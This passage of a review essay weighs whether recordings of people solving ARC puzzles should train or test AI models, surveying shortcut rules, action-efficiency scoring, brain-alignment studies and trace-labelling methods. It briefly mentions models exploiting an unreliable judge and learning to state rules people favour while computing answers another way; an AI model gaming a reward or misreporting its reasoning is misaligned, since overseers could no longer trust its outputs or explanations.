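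The tool also affects the remaining steps. Kim, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Addressing and Visualizing Misalignments in Human Task-Solving Trajectories*, point out that O2ARC has no crop button, so a person who wants to cut out the smallest rectangle in puzzle 23b5c85d has to copy it, paste it and resize the grid. In one trajectory, the user moved an object one step at a time, taking 16 actions when two would have been enough. Kim, Lee and Kim suspect that mismatches like these limit how well models trained on the traces generalise to unseen puzzles, but they see them as faults to repair, not as a reason to abandon the data.

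AlphaGo Zero's training gives a hint that the difference is not only in the interface. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero came to understand them much later in training than Silver and colleagues expected. If people and machines find different things easy, a lesson that starts with what people find easy may be badly ordered for a machine.

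This is the least tested of the three claims. It is most convincing for individual actions, since a network has no use for 16 nudges of a mouse, and less convincing for the idea behind them. "Find the smallest rectangle and return only that" is a short description of the rule whether or not the solver has eyes or a poor memory.

### How ARC systems work without the traces

Systems that do well on ARC show that recordings of people solving the puzzles are not necessary. Three approaches are especially relevant.

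Test-time training adapts a model to each puzzle as the model solves it. Given three example pairs, a system can hide the output of one pair, train itself to predict it from the other two, then repeat this for the remaining pairs. Rotated and recoloured copies of the grids provide more practice. Kim and colleagues criticise this approach for relying on static inputs and outputs, which do not show how a solution unfolds. But unlike any archive of traces, it draws its practice material from the puzzle at hand, even if the rule is completely new.

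Small recursive networks improve an answer by passing it through the same network many times. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Abstract Visual Reasoning via Understanding and Solving Reasoning Loop*, built one called USRL with only 7 million parameters. One module reads the examples and produces a numerical representation of the rule. A gate adjusts this representation based on the current state of the solution, and a second module uses it to produce a draft grid. The loop then repeats, up to 16 times. To decide when to stop, the system treats the draft as another example and checks whether the rule it implies is close enough to the rule in the real examples.

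USRL scored 47.2% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 44.6% for TRM and 40.3% for HRM, two earlier recursive networks. Its training objective rewards correct outputs and makes the rule representations from the same puzzle more similar, but includes no term for human actions. The design still imitates a person who drafts an answer, checks it and revises the rule. Adding the understanding module and its gate raised the score from 36.5% to 43.2%, so a general idea about how people reason helped without any recordings of human reasoning. This is weak evidence against Sutton's argument, although some far larger models score about twice as high.

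Those larger models are reasoning language models, such as OpenAI's o3-preview, which write out a long text before answering. R1-Zero is an example of the general training method, which is pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But this method does not guarantee success on grid puzzles, and R1 scored only 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

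### Human steps that are already in the model

R1-Zero did not really learn to reason without human examples. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from web pages and e-books. The company acknowledges that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a significant amount of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of the model, likewise attributes R1-Zero's abilities to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

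Pretraining matters because the training method depends on the model getting some answers right. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, they all earn the same reward for accuracy, and the model learns nothing about which line of reasoning was better. A model that succeeds 15.6% of the time, as the base model did on AIME, has a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 independent attempts right. A model that produced random text would almost never get one right, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because a game of Go always produces a winner, however badly both sides play.

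This reply weakens the claim that machines do best without human help, but it gives less support to ARCTraj. If language models have already learned from a vast amount of human problem-solving, 10,672 more examples may add very little. DeepSeek's pretraining data contains about 70 million tokens for every action in ARCTraj. The traces could still matter if they contain something rare in text, such as which shapes people treat as a unit and in what order they change them. Only experiments on unseen puzzles can settle whether they matter.

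DeepSeek also limits its claim to problems with a reliable way of checking answers. For tasks without one, such as writing, it still relies on human annotation and only a short period of reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit an unreliable judge. The case against human steps is therefore strong for ARC's training puzzles, which are easy to check, but weaker for the decisions Ought had in mind, where outcomes arrive too late to train on.

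### Winning without being readable

Games won, questions answered and grids matched all measure performance. Someone who wants human traces for interpretability could accept all these results and still want the traces, because the best-scoring method may be one that people cannot follow.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play, and later played variations that nobody had known more often. A professional can replay these moves, but the program chose them by running 1,600 search simulations, guided by a network that need not use human concepts. A person could also look at each of USRL's draft grids and see the answer change, but the rule behind the changes exists only as numbers.

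R1-Zero has the same problem in text. DeepSeek describes the model's reasoning as hard to read, partly because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the results easier to read.

The language reward constrains only a model's choice of words, and a model can describe a very strange method in good English. Training on human traces would constrain the moves themselves, which might reduce performance much more if the best available method is one that people would never use. The Go network that learnt from human games is a warning, since it played more like a person than its opponent did but lost to it.

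## A third view: use human traces to test AI, not to train it

Records of human solutions can be useful even to people who doubt that human steps suit a machine. They can give a model puzzles that people have already solved and compare how the model and the people approached them. The human data isn't used in training, so it cannot hold the model back. A few hundred solved puzzles may be enough for the comparison.

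The case for testing AI against human traces starts with the fact that ARC scores only results. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argued that this makes it hard to tell whether a solver's process resembles a person's. Much of the work on this problem comes from the group of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

### Right grids from unintended rules

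Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rule along with each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that Mitchell and two co-authors designed to be easy for people and published in 2023. Its 480 test grids cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three grids per puzzle. Beger and Yi's group compared the models with people using unpublished answers from the 2023 study, whose participants saw the puzzles as images and wrote down their rule after a correct answer.

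The group then sorted the rules by hand. They labeled a rule "correct-intended" if it fitted the examples using the intended concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted them in some other way, in effect a shortcut, and incorrect if it did not fit them. One member classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. When four members independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85%.

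In one puzzle, the highest and lowest objects disappear and the rest stay. A participant and Claude both wrote almost exactly that. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This shortcut worked on every example only because the models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Other shortcuts gave the right answer. In a puzzle where the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle, Claude sorted the rarest digits and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

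The table gives the results when the models received text and could run Python code. The last four columns show which rules each solver used to produce its correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Shortcut | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
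| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Shortcuts and incorrect rules account for about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the group could not classify nearly a fifth of the human rules, which were missing or unclear. If those people had found the intended rule as often as the others, the human figure would be about 9%. If they had all used shortcuts, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The lower figure seems more likely, since an online participant who wrote a vague sentence was probably rushing rather than using an unusual rule, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

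The people also saw pictures while the models saw digits, which may explain some of the difference between their rules. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. Someone given a table of digits might write about rows and values too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing whether high scores on these digit inputs show humanlike abstraction, and that the models' shortcuts undermine that inference however people would do with the same input.

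They also tried replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, such as a question mark for 1, which changes nothing about the puzzles. In two runs on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The group suspects that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. This was a preliminary test of one model.

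With images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. Even with Python, o3 got only 29% of the test grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini got 6% right and stated the intended rule for 24%. The group found visual errors, such as a grid of the wrong size or a shape slightly out of place, in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's.

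This analysis assumes that a model's stated rule reflects how it got its answer. The group found that the rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases, but a rule can describe a grid without having produced it. The rules also vary between runs. When the group gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, the rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the grids. The percentages are therefore better evidence of a model's tendencies than of how it solves any particular puzzle.

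### Testing the same rule again

Sorting rules by hand is slow and takes judgement. It is quicker to check whether a model that solves one grid can solve others with the same rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a generator for puzzles on the same 16 concepts and reviewed 1,600 of them by hand, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight reasoning models whose weights are public. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. So in about three out of four puzzles where it got at least one grid right, it got another wrong.

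Qwen's failures were not spread evenly. A model with an independent 63% chance on every grid would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. Qwen seems to apply some rules reliably and many others inconsistently, which a single test grid cannot reveal.

This study updates the earlier one less than its date suggests. Its models are newer than o3 but not the strongest available. Mondorf and colleagues did not sort the models' stated rules or test people on the new puzzles, so they cannot show whether shortcuts have become rarer. The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles, so older scores may overstate the models' ability. The models may have trained on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder.

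Mondorf and colleagues also recorded a model's internal state after it had read a puzzle's examples, and measured how often two puzzles with the same label lay closer together than two with different labels. Chance would give 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B the figure peaked at 73% when the label was the operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving, and was 65% at the same point when the label was the concept. The peak barely fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They did not test whether the model uses this grouping to find its answers. Without data on how people would group the same puzzles, it is also unclear whether the model's sorting by operation resembles theirs.

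In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on five uses of each puzzle's rule. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. On the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the models solved 63–89% in the ordinary format but passed all five tests on only 21–58%. Part of the drop occurs because failing any one test is enough to fail a puzzle. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort.

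*PotARCin* includes people's wrong answers among its faulty pairs, some of them from H-ARC, a large set of human solutions. These human errors were generally harder for models to reject than computer-made ones. On 50 new puzzles, the five models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong grids that people had made by accident or on purpose. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of them, but at most 3% of any kind of computer-made error. People's mistakes often come from a nearly correct reading of the rule, so they test whether a model can tell the rule from similar ones. Some may follow a different rule that also fits the examples, in which case accepting them is not clearly a mistake.

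### Scoring the stages of a solution

*Reasoning Like Humans*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, goes further and argues that ARC should score how a model arrives at its answer. It divides human-like reasoning on ARC into three stages: forming a representation, selecting a problem space, and heuristic search, which means trying promising options first. In the smallest-rectangle puzzle, 23b5c85d, a solver might first see rectangles rather than loose cells, then decide that the answer is one of them, and finally try properties such as colour, position and size until one fits every example. Unlike a score for the final grid alone, a score for each stage would distinguish a model that never saw the rectangles from one that saw them but picked the wrong property.

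The paper reports that in preliminary tests on ConceptARC, high-performing models were much less reliable at this intermediate level. It then proposes a model with one component for each stage, using its theory of human reasoning to design a solver as well as to test one.

The stages are hard to choose. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) also describes a solver modelled on human cognition, but its stages are to explain each example, infer the common rule, and deduce the answer. A model could do well on one set of stages and badly on the other. Recordings of people might show which set is closer to what they do, but a log of mouse actions starts late, when a person may already have found the rule.

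### Time, tokens and actions

Recordings that contain no rules or stages still show how much effort people spent. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the time people took over a problem with the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote before answering. They tested DeepSeek-R1 first, then five more open-weight models. The models tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and logic, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

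Critics replied that a correlation in behaviour does not establish a similar mechanism, and that the written reasoning may not fully reflect how the model reaches its answer. De Varda and colleagues answered that the correlation is still worth explaining, and that the length of a model's written reasoning can track human effort even if the text is not faithful. Both sides can be right, because a harder problem may take more work for almost any method, so human and model effort could rise together even if the two reason differently.

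Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked more closely at the ARC puzzles in these data and found that human time was only weakly related to the length of a model's reasoning, with rank correlations across puzzles of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. Among people working on the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than failed ones, partly because people who failed sometimes gave up after a few edits. The models instead wrote about twice as much when they failed as when they succeeded, and this contrast with people remained after Wang adjusted for the difficulty of each puzzle.

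These results are limited because the data contain only one attempt per model per puzzle. The adjusted comparison therefore compares one model's failure with another model's success. The results still show why correlation across puzzles is a poor guide to method, since two solvers can find the same puzzles hard and respond in opposite ways, one by stopping and the other by continuing to write.

ARC Prize's official scoring for ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the median for human players, which comes from recordings of 458 people playing the games. If the median for a level is 40 actions, a system that needs 80 scores below the maximum, and one that needs 20 scores at least as high as one that needs 40.

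So the score measures efficiency against a human standard, and it penalizes a system for using more actions than people do but not for using fewer. Astra used about half the median number of actions, which is as far from typical human play as using twice the median would be, but it lost no points for this. Also, only people who finished a level count towards its median, so in the public game that two testers beat, the median for the last level comes from those two people. Neither point is a serious flaw for ARC Prize's purpose, which is to measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game. They matter only to someone who reads a high score as evidence of human-like play.

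### Learning games in a brain scanner

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used much richer data, from 32 people who learnt simple video games while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The games were grid-worlds with coloured shapes and no instructions, so players had to discover the rules, much as in ARC-AGI-3. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games, receiving the positions and colours of the objects as text.

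The main behavioural measure was the number of steps a player took before first winning a level. Botos and colleagues compared each model's distribution of step counts with the human distribution, using a distance that is zero when the two are identical. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. Two systems that learnt each game from scratch by reinforcement learning scored above 3, because they needed far more practice.

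A model can score well on this measure while failing most of its levels. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, won only 11% of its levels, compared with 75% for people, yet it was within 0.65 of the human distribution. This is probably because a level the model never wins has no first win to count. DeepSeek V4-Flash, the least human-like of the eight models on this measure, won 59% of its levels, the second-highest share.

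The models also took more steps than people to win a level again, with medians ranging from 45 to 88, compared with a typical 32 for people. Smaller models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their written reasoning. The larger DeepSeek models rarely did this.

For the brain comparison, Botos and colleagues used the models' internal states to predict the scans. The reasoning models' states predicted brain activity about ten times better than those of the reinforcement learning systems, and more than six times better than those of the same networks with random weights. Their tests traced this similarity to how the models represented the current state of the game, not to planning or reasoning. A model can therefore represent a game much as the brain does and still choose its moves differently. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted the scans best,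 but DeepSeek V4-Pro behaved most like people.

*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compared general models of images and text with models specialised for taking actions, using brain scans of people playing Atari-style games. The two types matched the brain for different reasons, but their accuracy in predicting the scans did not reveal this.

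### Models built to make human mistakes

A stricter test of a theory of human reasoning is whether it predicts people's mistakes. To run this test, Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *From Priors to Predictions*, built small neural networks and compared their answers with people's in CogARC, a set of 75 ARC puzzles with 13,606 human attempts. Before training, the researchers turned each grid into a graph, a set of points with optional links between them. A point could stand for a cell, a connected region or a whole colour, and this choice represented what a solver assumes is important. They trained each network only on the few examples in one puzzle.

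In one puzzle, connected regions of fewer than three cells turn green. When each point stood for a region and carried its colour and size, the network learnt the rule from four examples. When Do and colleagues removed the sizes, the network never found the correct answer. It sometimes made the two most common human mistakes, which were to recolour either the blue regions or both the blue and the grey ones. People who made these mistakes may have assumed that only colour mattered.

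A second puzzle requires completing a pattern by rotating it, but many people mirror it instead. An automatic search over graphs reproduced the correct answer using links between all cells, and the mirrored answer using links only between neighbours. In a third puzzle, about filling an enclosed area, the same graph led to both the correct answer and a common mistake, depending on which points the network relied on.

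So the approach can explain a human error in at least two ways. The person may have seen the grid in the wrong terms, or seen it in the right terms and overlooked something. The answer alone does not always show which happened. The search was also given the human answer to reproduce, so its success shows that some set of assumptions could have led to that answer, not that the person made them. Do and colleagues describe the networks as tools for testing ideas about how people reason, not as human-like reasoners.

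In *A Neurosymbolic Model of Human Reasoning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, LeGris, Lake and Gureckis combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. People often make errors on ARC and sometimes never find the true rule, so the paper explores the hypothesis that human reasoning on the puzzles is approximate. If so, a model that always finds the exact rule would describe human reasoning less accurately than an approximate one, even though it would solve the puzzles better than people do.

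### From measuring a model to changing it

Testing a model does not improve it. Someone has to act on the results, and the fix may not involve human data. For example, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC on their new puzzles and found that it solved all ten test grids for only 2% of the puzzles. They suspected that it had learnt partial rules or shortcuts, so they raised the number of examples per puzzle from 3 to 24, and the figure rose to 58%. The test was useful, but the fix relied on extra examples, which a solver does not get with a real ARC puzzle.

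Developers could instead train on the measure directly, by rewarding models for stating the intended rule. That would be process supervision, which the third view was supposed to avoid. It would also make the measure less informative, since a model could learn to state the rules people like while still computing its answers from the digits.

Many of the faults in these studies can be found without human data. Swapping digits for symbols or adding test grids can reveal a rule that does not generalise. Human data is needed to find out whether people would recognise a model's rule and could predict from it, which matters more for interpretability than for scores. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be an advantage, as in finding new patterns in protein sequences, but argue that people need to share a system's abstractions to work with it and understand its explanations.

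Tests of AI against human traces have so far compared only rules, times, action counts and final grids, which are a small part of what a trace contains. None compares a person's sequence of moves on a puzzle with a model's, although ARCTraj would allow this for the puzzles it covers. Such a test would depend on how well the traces record what people were doing.

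## Do the recordings capture human reasoning?

Any comparison between a person's moves and a model's depends on how well the person's moves were recorded, and so does any model trained on the recordings. Researchers have published five main sets of recordings of people solving ARC puzzles. Together they show clearly how often people succeed, how long they hesitate and which mistakes they share. They contain much less about why a person made a particular move, which is the information most needed to make AI interpretable.

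### Five sets of recordings

In *Fast and Flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues asked people to solve ten ARC puzzles each and describe the rules they found. LARC, from *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021), splits the work between two people. A describer solves a puzzle and writes instructions, and a builder tries to produce the answer from them without seeing the examples.

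LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, extended the method of Johnson's group from 40 puzzles to all 800 public ones in ARC-AGI-1. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and gave most of them five random puzzles. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, wanted to see how the same person handles many different rules, so for CogARC they gave every participant the same 75 puzzles and up to two hours. ARCTraj comes from users of the O2ARC website, some of whom took part in an event called Happy ARC Day. ARC Prize's recordings instead show people playing the ARC-AGI-3 games.

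| Dataset | People and puzzles | What it records | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 10 puzzles each, from a set of 40 | Pixel-level edits, written rules | 83.8% |
| LARC | Describers and builders, 400 puzzles | Written instructions, and whether a builder could follow them | Working instructions for 88% of puzzles |
| H-ARC | 1,729 people, 800 puzzles | Mostly pixel-level edits, with times and written descriptions | 76.2% on training puzzles, 64.2% on evaluation puzzles |
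| ARCTraj | 100 to 327 people, 400 puzzles | Selections and object-level actions, with grids and times | 82.3% of traces |
| CogARC | 260 people, 75 puzzles | Pixel-level edits, times and, online, switches to the examples | 89.5% supervised, 80.1% online |

The range for ARCTraj reflects inconsistent participant counts in its own documentation. Kim and colleagues give about 100 in one place and more than 300 in another, and they counted 327 in an earlier draft. An average of 13.9 people attempted each puzzle, so each person would have attempted about 56 puzzles if there were 100 participants, or about 17 if there were 327. With only 100 participants, the traces would reflect the habits of a small, practised group.

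Each puzzle also has 25.5 traces on average, so people left nearly two traces per puzzle they attempted. A second trace may be a new attempt after a failure, or a replay of a puzzle the person had already solved, which would not show them working it out. The earlier draft gives an average of 42.7 seconds per puzzle, while people in H-ARC took 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the same 400 puzzles. Faster tools may explain some of this gap, and H-ARC's figure may include time spent writing. Practised or repeat solvers would also be faster.

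### Where people slow down and where they go wrong

H-ARC gives the most careful estimate of how well ordinary people do. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learnt only whether each answer was right. They solved training puzzles 59.9% of the time on the first attempt, 72.6% within two and 76.2% within three. For evaluation puzzles, the figures were 47.8%, 60.2% and 64.2%. About a quarter of the people who worked on evaluation puzzles left before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues also calculated accuracy on those puzzles as if the dropouts had failed every remaining puzzle, which gives 55.9%, or solved every one, which gives 68.9%.

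At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles, although only about ten people tried each. LeGris and colleagues caution that the averages describe what paid online workers do at a given rate of pay, not a fixed human ability. CogARC's higher scores likewise reflect the conditions of the study. Its supervised participants worked on a video call with an experimenter, and Ahn and colleagues chose only puzzles whose output is the same size as the input. That choice removed a common source of error, since nearly a third of the wrong answers on H-ARC's training puzzles had the wrong dimensions.

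About one in ten wrong answers in H-ARC was a copy of a grid on the screen, usually the test input. Errors varied more on harder puzzles, but in CogARC people often made the same ones. Ahn and colleagues counted an error as common if at least five people submitted the same wrong grid on their first attempt. In one puzzle, which requires completing a rotated pattern, 71 people gave one of three common wrong answers and 54 gave the correct one. Random clicking would not produce this pattern of errors, so people seem to have found a different rule that looked plausible and applied it consistently.

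For anyone who wants to use action logs, CogARC's most important finding is that people waited longer before their first edit on harder puzzles. Ahn and colleagues based their difficulty score on how many attempts people needed. In the online experiment, the time between seeing a puzzle and making the first edit had a correlation of 0.69 with difficulty across puzzles. The number of edits people made beyond the minimum needed to reach the grid they submitted had almost no correlation with difficulty (−0.01).

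Most of the difficulty of an ARC puzzle therefore seems to come before the first edit, when an action log records only elapsed time. LeGris and colleagues found similar evidence in H-ARC. In successful solutions, pauses of at least five seconds totaled an average of 66 seconds per attempt on training puzzles and 97 seconds on evaluation puzzles, excluding time spent writing.

The edits that follow are a poor guide to whether the person understood the puzzle. In the two puzzles that Ahn and colleagues examined closely, many people reached a common wrong answer as directly as others reached the right one. Some started again partway through and arrived at the same wrong grid. Solvers' edits overlapped more on easy puzzles than on hard ones, with a correlation of −0.83 between overlap and difficulty, but part of this is automatic because people who reach different wrong answers must have coloured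 different cells.

People also started editing sooner as the two hours went on, but their accuracy fell slightly, perhaps from fatigue. CogARC is therefore weak evidence that people build up reusable ARC strategies as they practise, which is roughly the assumption behind ARCTraj's strategy templates.

### How the interface shapes the traces

Besides timings and errors, Kim and colleagues find regularities in the actions recorded in ARCTraj, which they treat as evidence of how people reason. Object-level actions make up 15.2% of the steps in ARCTraj and 0.9% in H-ARC. A fair comparison with H-ARC leaves out selections, which raises the ARCTraj figure to 37.7%. Kim and colleagues take this difference to mean that ARCTraj captures reasoning at a higher level.

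The two interfaces offer different tools, however. O2ARC has a button for every object-level action. H-ARC's interface let participants copy and paste a selection or fill an area with one colour, but had no buttons for moving, rotating or flipping. A participant who thought "slide the red square to the right" had to recolour cells in both places, and the log shows only the recoloured cells. H-ARC participants also started from an empty three-by-three grid unless they chose to copy the test input, whereas O2ARC users started with the test input, which gave them shapes to move. The logs may therefore differ even where people reasoned in the same way.

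The buttons also affect how often different people's traces contain the same grids, even when their plans are the same. Suppose two people both want a magenta three-by-three square on an empty background. With copy and paste, each gets there in one step, with no half-finished grids. If they paint cell by cell, they could pass through any of 510 half-finished grids, and two people who paint in different orders may share none of them. In ARCTraj, 43.7% of the distinct grids appear in more than one trace, compared with 11.4% in H-ARC. Kim and colleagues see this overlap as a sign of "shared cognitive structures", but it also depends on the tools people use.

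O2ARC's reward system probably also affects what the recordings capture. According to the earlier draft, the score for a correct answer depended on the time taken and the number of actions, and each wrong submission took away one of the user's three hearts. People who want a high score have good reason to work out the answer first and then enter it in as few steps as they can. This makes the traces tidy, but the log can't record the exploration people do in their heads.

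Kim and colleagues also report that people made a single selection before 63.7% of operations, and at most four before 91.1%. They interpret the selections as shifts of attention, and the short runs of selections as quick exploration before a decision. But painting a particular region takes at least one selection, so the 63.7% may be people telling the tool where to act. Longer runs may not be exploration either. O2ARC adds each newly clicked cell to the current selection, so someone who has already decided to recolour an L-shaped group of cells may need several clicks to select it. The longest run before a single operation was 386 selections, which looks more like someone collecting cells than shifting attention.

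The percentage also covers only about 37,100 of the 84,123 actions in ARCTraj that aren't selections. The other 47,000 probably include submissions, undo steps and repeated operations on a region the user had already selected.

Most selections were small, usually no larger than three cells by three, and squares and thin bars were especially common. Sizes of 1, 4, 9 and 16 cells stood out. This could reflect a human preference for compact shapes, as Kim and colleagues suggest. It could equally reflect the puzzles, which contain many small squares and bars, and a tool that selects rectangles. The published distributions do not compare people's selections with the shapes available in each grid, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

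The colour figures, such as the count of 266 puzzles that need only colours from the test input, describe the puzzles and not how people solved them. Kim and colleagues do compare the possible sources of colours with the colours people used, and find that people used colours from the example outputs more often than the puzzles require. But this is only an estimate, because the logs do not record where a person got a colour.

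### Inferring intentions from popular grids

ARCTraj does not record people's intentions, so Kim, Lee and Kim try to infer them from grids that many people pass through. They assume that people solving the same puzzle mostly follow similar strategies.

Let T be the set of traces for one puzzle and N(s) the number of traces that visit the grid s. A grid is a popular state if

N(s) ≥ √|T|

With 25 traces, the threshold is five visits. The method then cuts each trace at its popular states and treats the actions between two successive popular states as one intention. These actions all get the same label, the pair of grids at either end.

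Suppose a trace passes through grids A, B, C, D and E, of which A, C and E are popular. The two actions from A to C get the label (A, C), and the two from C to E get (C, E). If the person then moves from E to an unpopular grid and submits it, the actions after E get no label, because the algorithm assigns labels only when a trace reaches another popular grid.

For each intention, Kim, Lee and Kim imagine an ideal action that would lead straight from one popular state to the next. They compare it with what the person did, and sort the mismatches into three types:

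- **Functional inadequacy in tools.** The person took several actions because no button could make the change in one.
- **User unfamiliarity with tools.** The person took several actions although one available button would have been enough.
- **Cognitive dissonance in users.** The trace ended in a wrong answer. In psychology the term usually means the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, but here it covers any misunderstanding of the puzzle.

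The detection algorithm follows the same order. It finds the popular states, checks whether a single action connects each pair, and, if none does, searches the available actions for one that would. Finally, it compares the final grid with the correct answer.

| Type | Share of intentions | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | 91.11% | 49.57% |
| Functional inadequacy | 4.15% | 27.54% |
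| User unfamiliarity | 2.31% | 11.30% |
| Cognitive dissonance | 2.43% | 11.59% |

Missing buttons account for more actions than the other two types of mismatch combined. A stretch with a missing button contains on average about 12 times as many actions as one without a mismatch. Only 35.24% of complete traces had no mismatches. This is a problem for cloning the raw logs, because half of the actions a model would learn to copy are workarounds, detours and steps in failed stretches.

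The 91.11% is less reassuring than it sounds because an intention counts as aligned when the person got from one popular grid to the next in a single action. The figure measures how well the tool suited the step, and it would be the same whatever the person was thinking.

The cognitive dissonance category has a similar problem. Kim, Lee and Kim acknowledge that a wrong final grid can come from a wrong idea or from a slip in carrying out the right one, and that the logs don't show which, so they treat every failure as a wrong idea. In their visual analysis of puzzle 53b68214, where people had to extend the grid to ten rows and continue a pattern, they also treat loops, such as pasting something and then undoing it, as a sign of confusion. Some of those people may have been testing a hypothesis, which is about as clear an example of reasoning as a log is likely to contain.

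### When popularity misleads

The labels depend on the threshold for calling a state popular. Kim, Lee and Kim tried log x, √x and 0.2x, where x is the number of traces, and found an average of 11.4, 6.5 and 7.1 popular states respectively. They describe this as a sign of robustness, but √x and 0.2x were almost guaranteed to give similar counts, because both equal 5 when x is 25, roughly the number of traces per puzzle. At that point log x is about 3.2, and it produced nearly twice as many popular states as √x.

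Their own analysis of puzzle 23b5c85d, where the answer is the smallest rectangle, shows that the same actions can be interpreted differently depending on which grids are popular. If only the starting grid and the answer are popular, a person who copies, pastes and resizes counts as having run into a missing crop button. If the grids in between are popular too, each of those steps counts as a separate and perfectly aligned intention.

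The method is also weakest where people's strategies differ most. Kim, Lee and Kim list puzzles in which users produced many different grids. One is 0dfd9992, which asks the solver to fill in missing parts of a pattern and takes at least ten actions. Because users have few grids in common, there are few popular states, and a single label may have to cover a long and varied stretch of work. A record of how people think would be most useful for puzzles like this.

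CogARC raises a more serious difficulty for the labelling algorithm, which assumes that most people follow a correct procedure. In the rotated-pattern puzzle, more people gave a common wrong answer than the right one. If 20 people out of 100 reach the same wrong grid, it passes the threshold of ten, and the algorithm gives the actions leading up to it an intention label like any other. The labels would not indicate to a model trained on them that this intention came from a misreading. A researcher could discard failed traces first, but this would also discard the evidence of how people go wrong.

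### One log, several reasons

Even with perfect tools and well-chosen thresholds, an intention label describes a change in the grid, not the reason for it. One grid from puzzle 23b5c85d, shown in Kim and colleagues' earlier draft, contains four rectangles. The yellow one has 85 visible cells, the blue one 36, the green one 20 and the magenta one 9. The correct answer is the magenta rectangle because it is the smallest.

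Four people could each select the magenta rectangle, copy it, paste it and submit, all for different reasons, and leave the same log, with the same popular states and labels. One might compare the rectangles by size. Another might notice that magenta is the rarest colour in the grid. A third might choose the rectangle that lies on top of another, since the magenta one covers part of the yellow one's edge. The fourth might have no rule and pick the one that looks odd.

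With a crop button, the trace would be even less informative. It would go from the starting grid to the answer in one action, so the intention label would be the pair (starting grid, answer), which the puzzle already supplies.

Traces of puzzles that take many steps show more of a person's reasoning. In c0f76784, the order in which people fill the hollow squares at least hints at which ones they grouped together. But people compare the sizes in their heads, without using the mouse, just as they compare the rectangles.

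### Asking people what they were thinking

The obvious way to find out how people reasoned is to ask them, as Johnson and colleagues, LARC and H-ARC all did. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust the answers.

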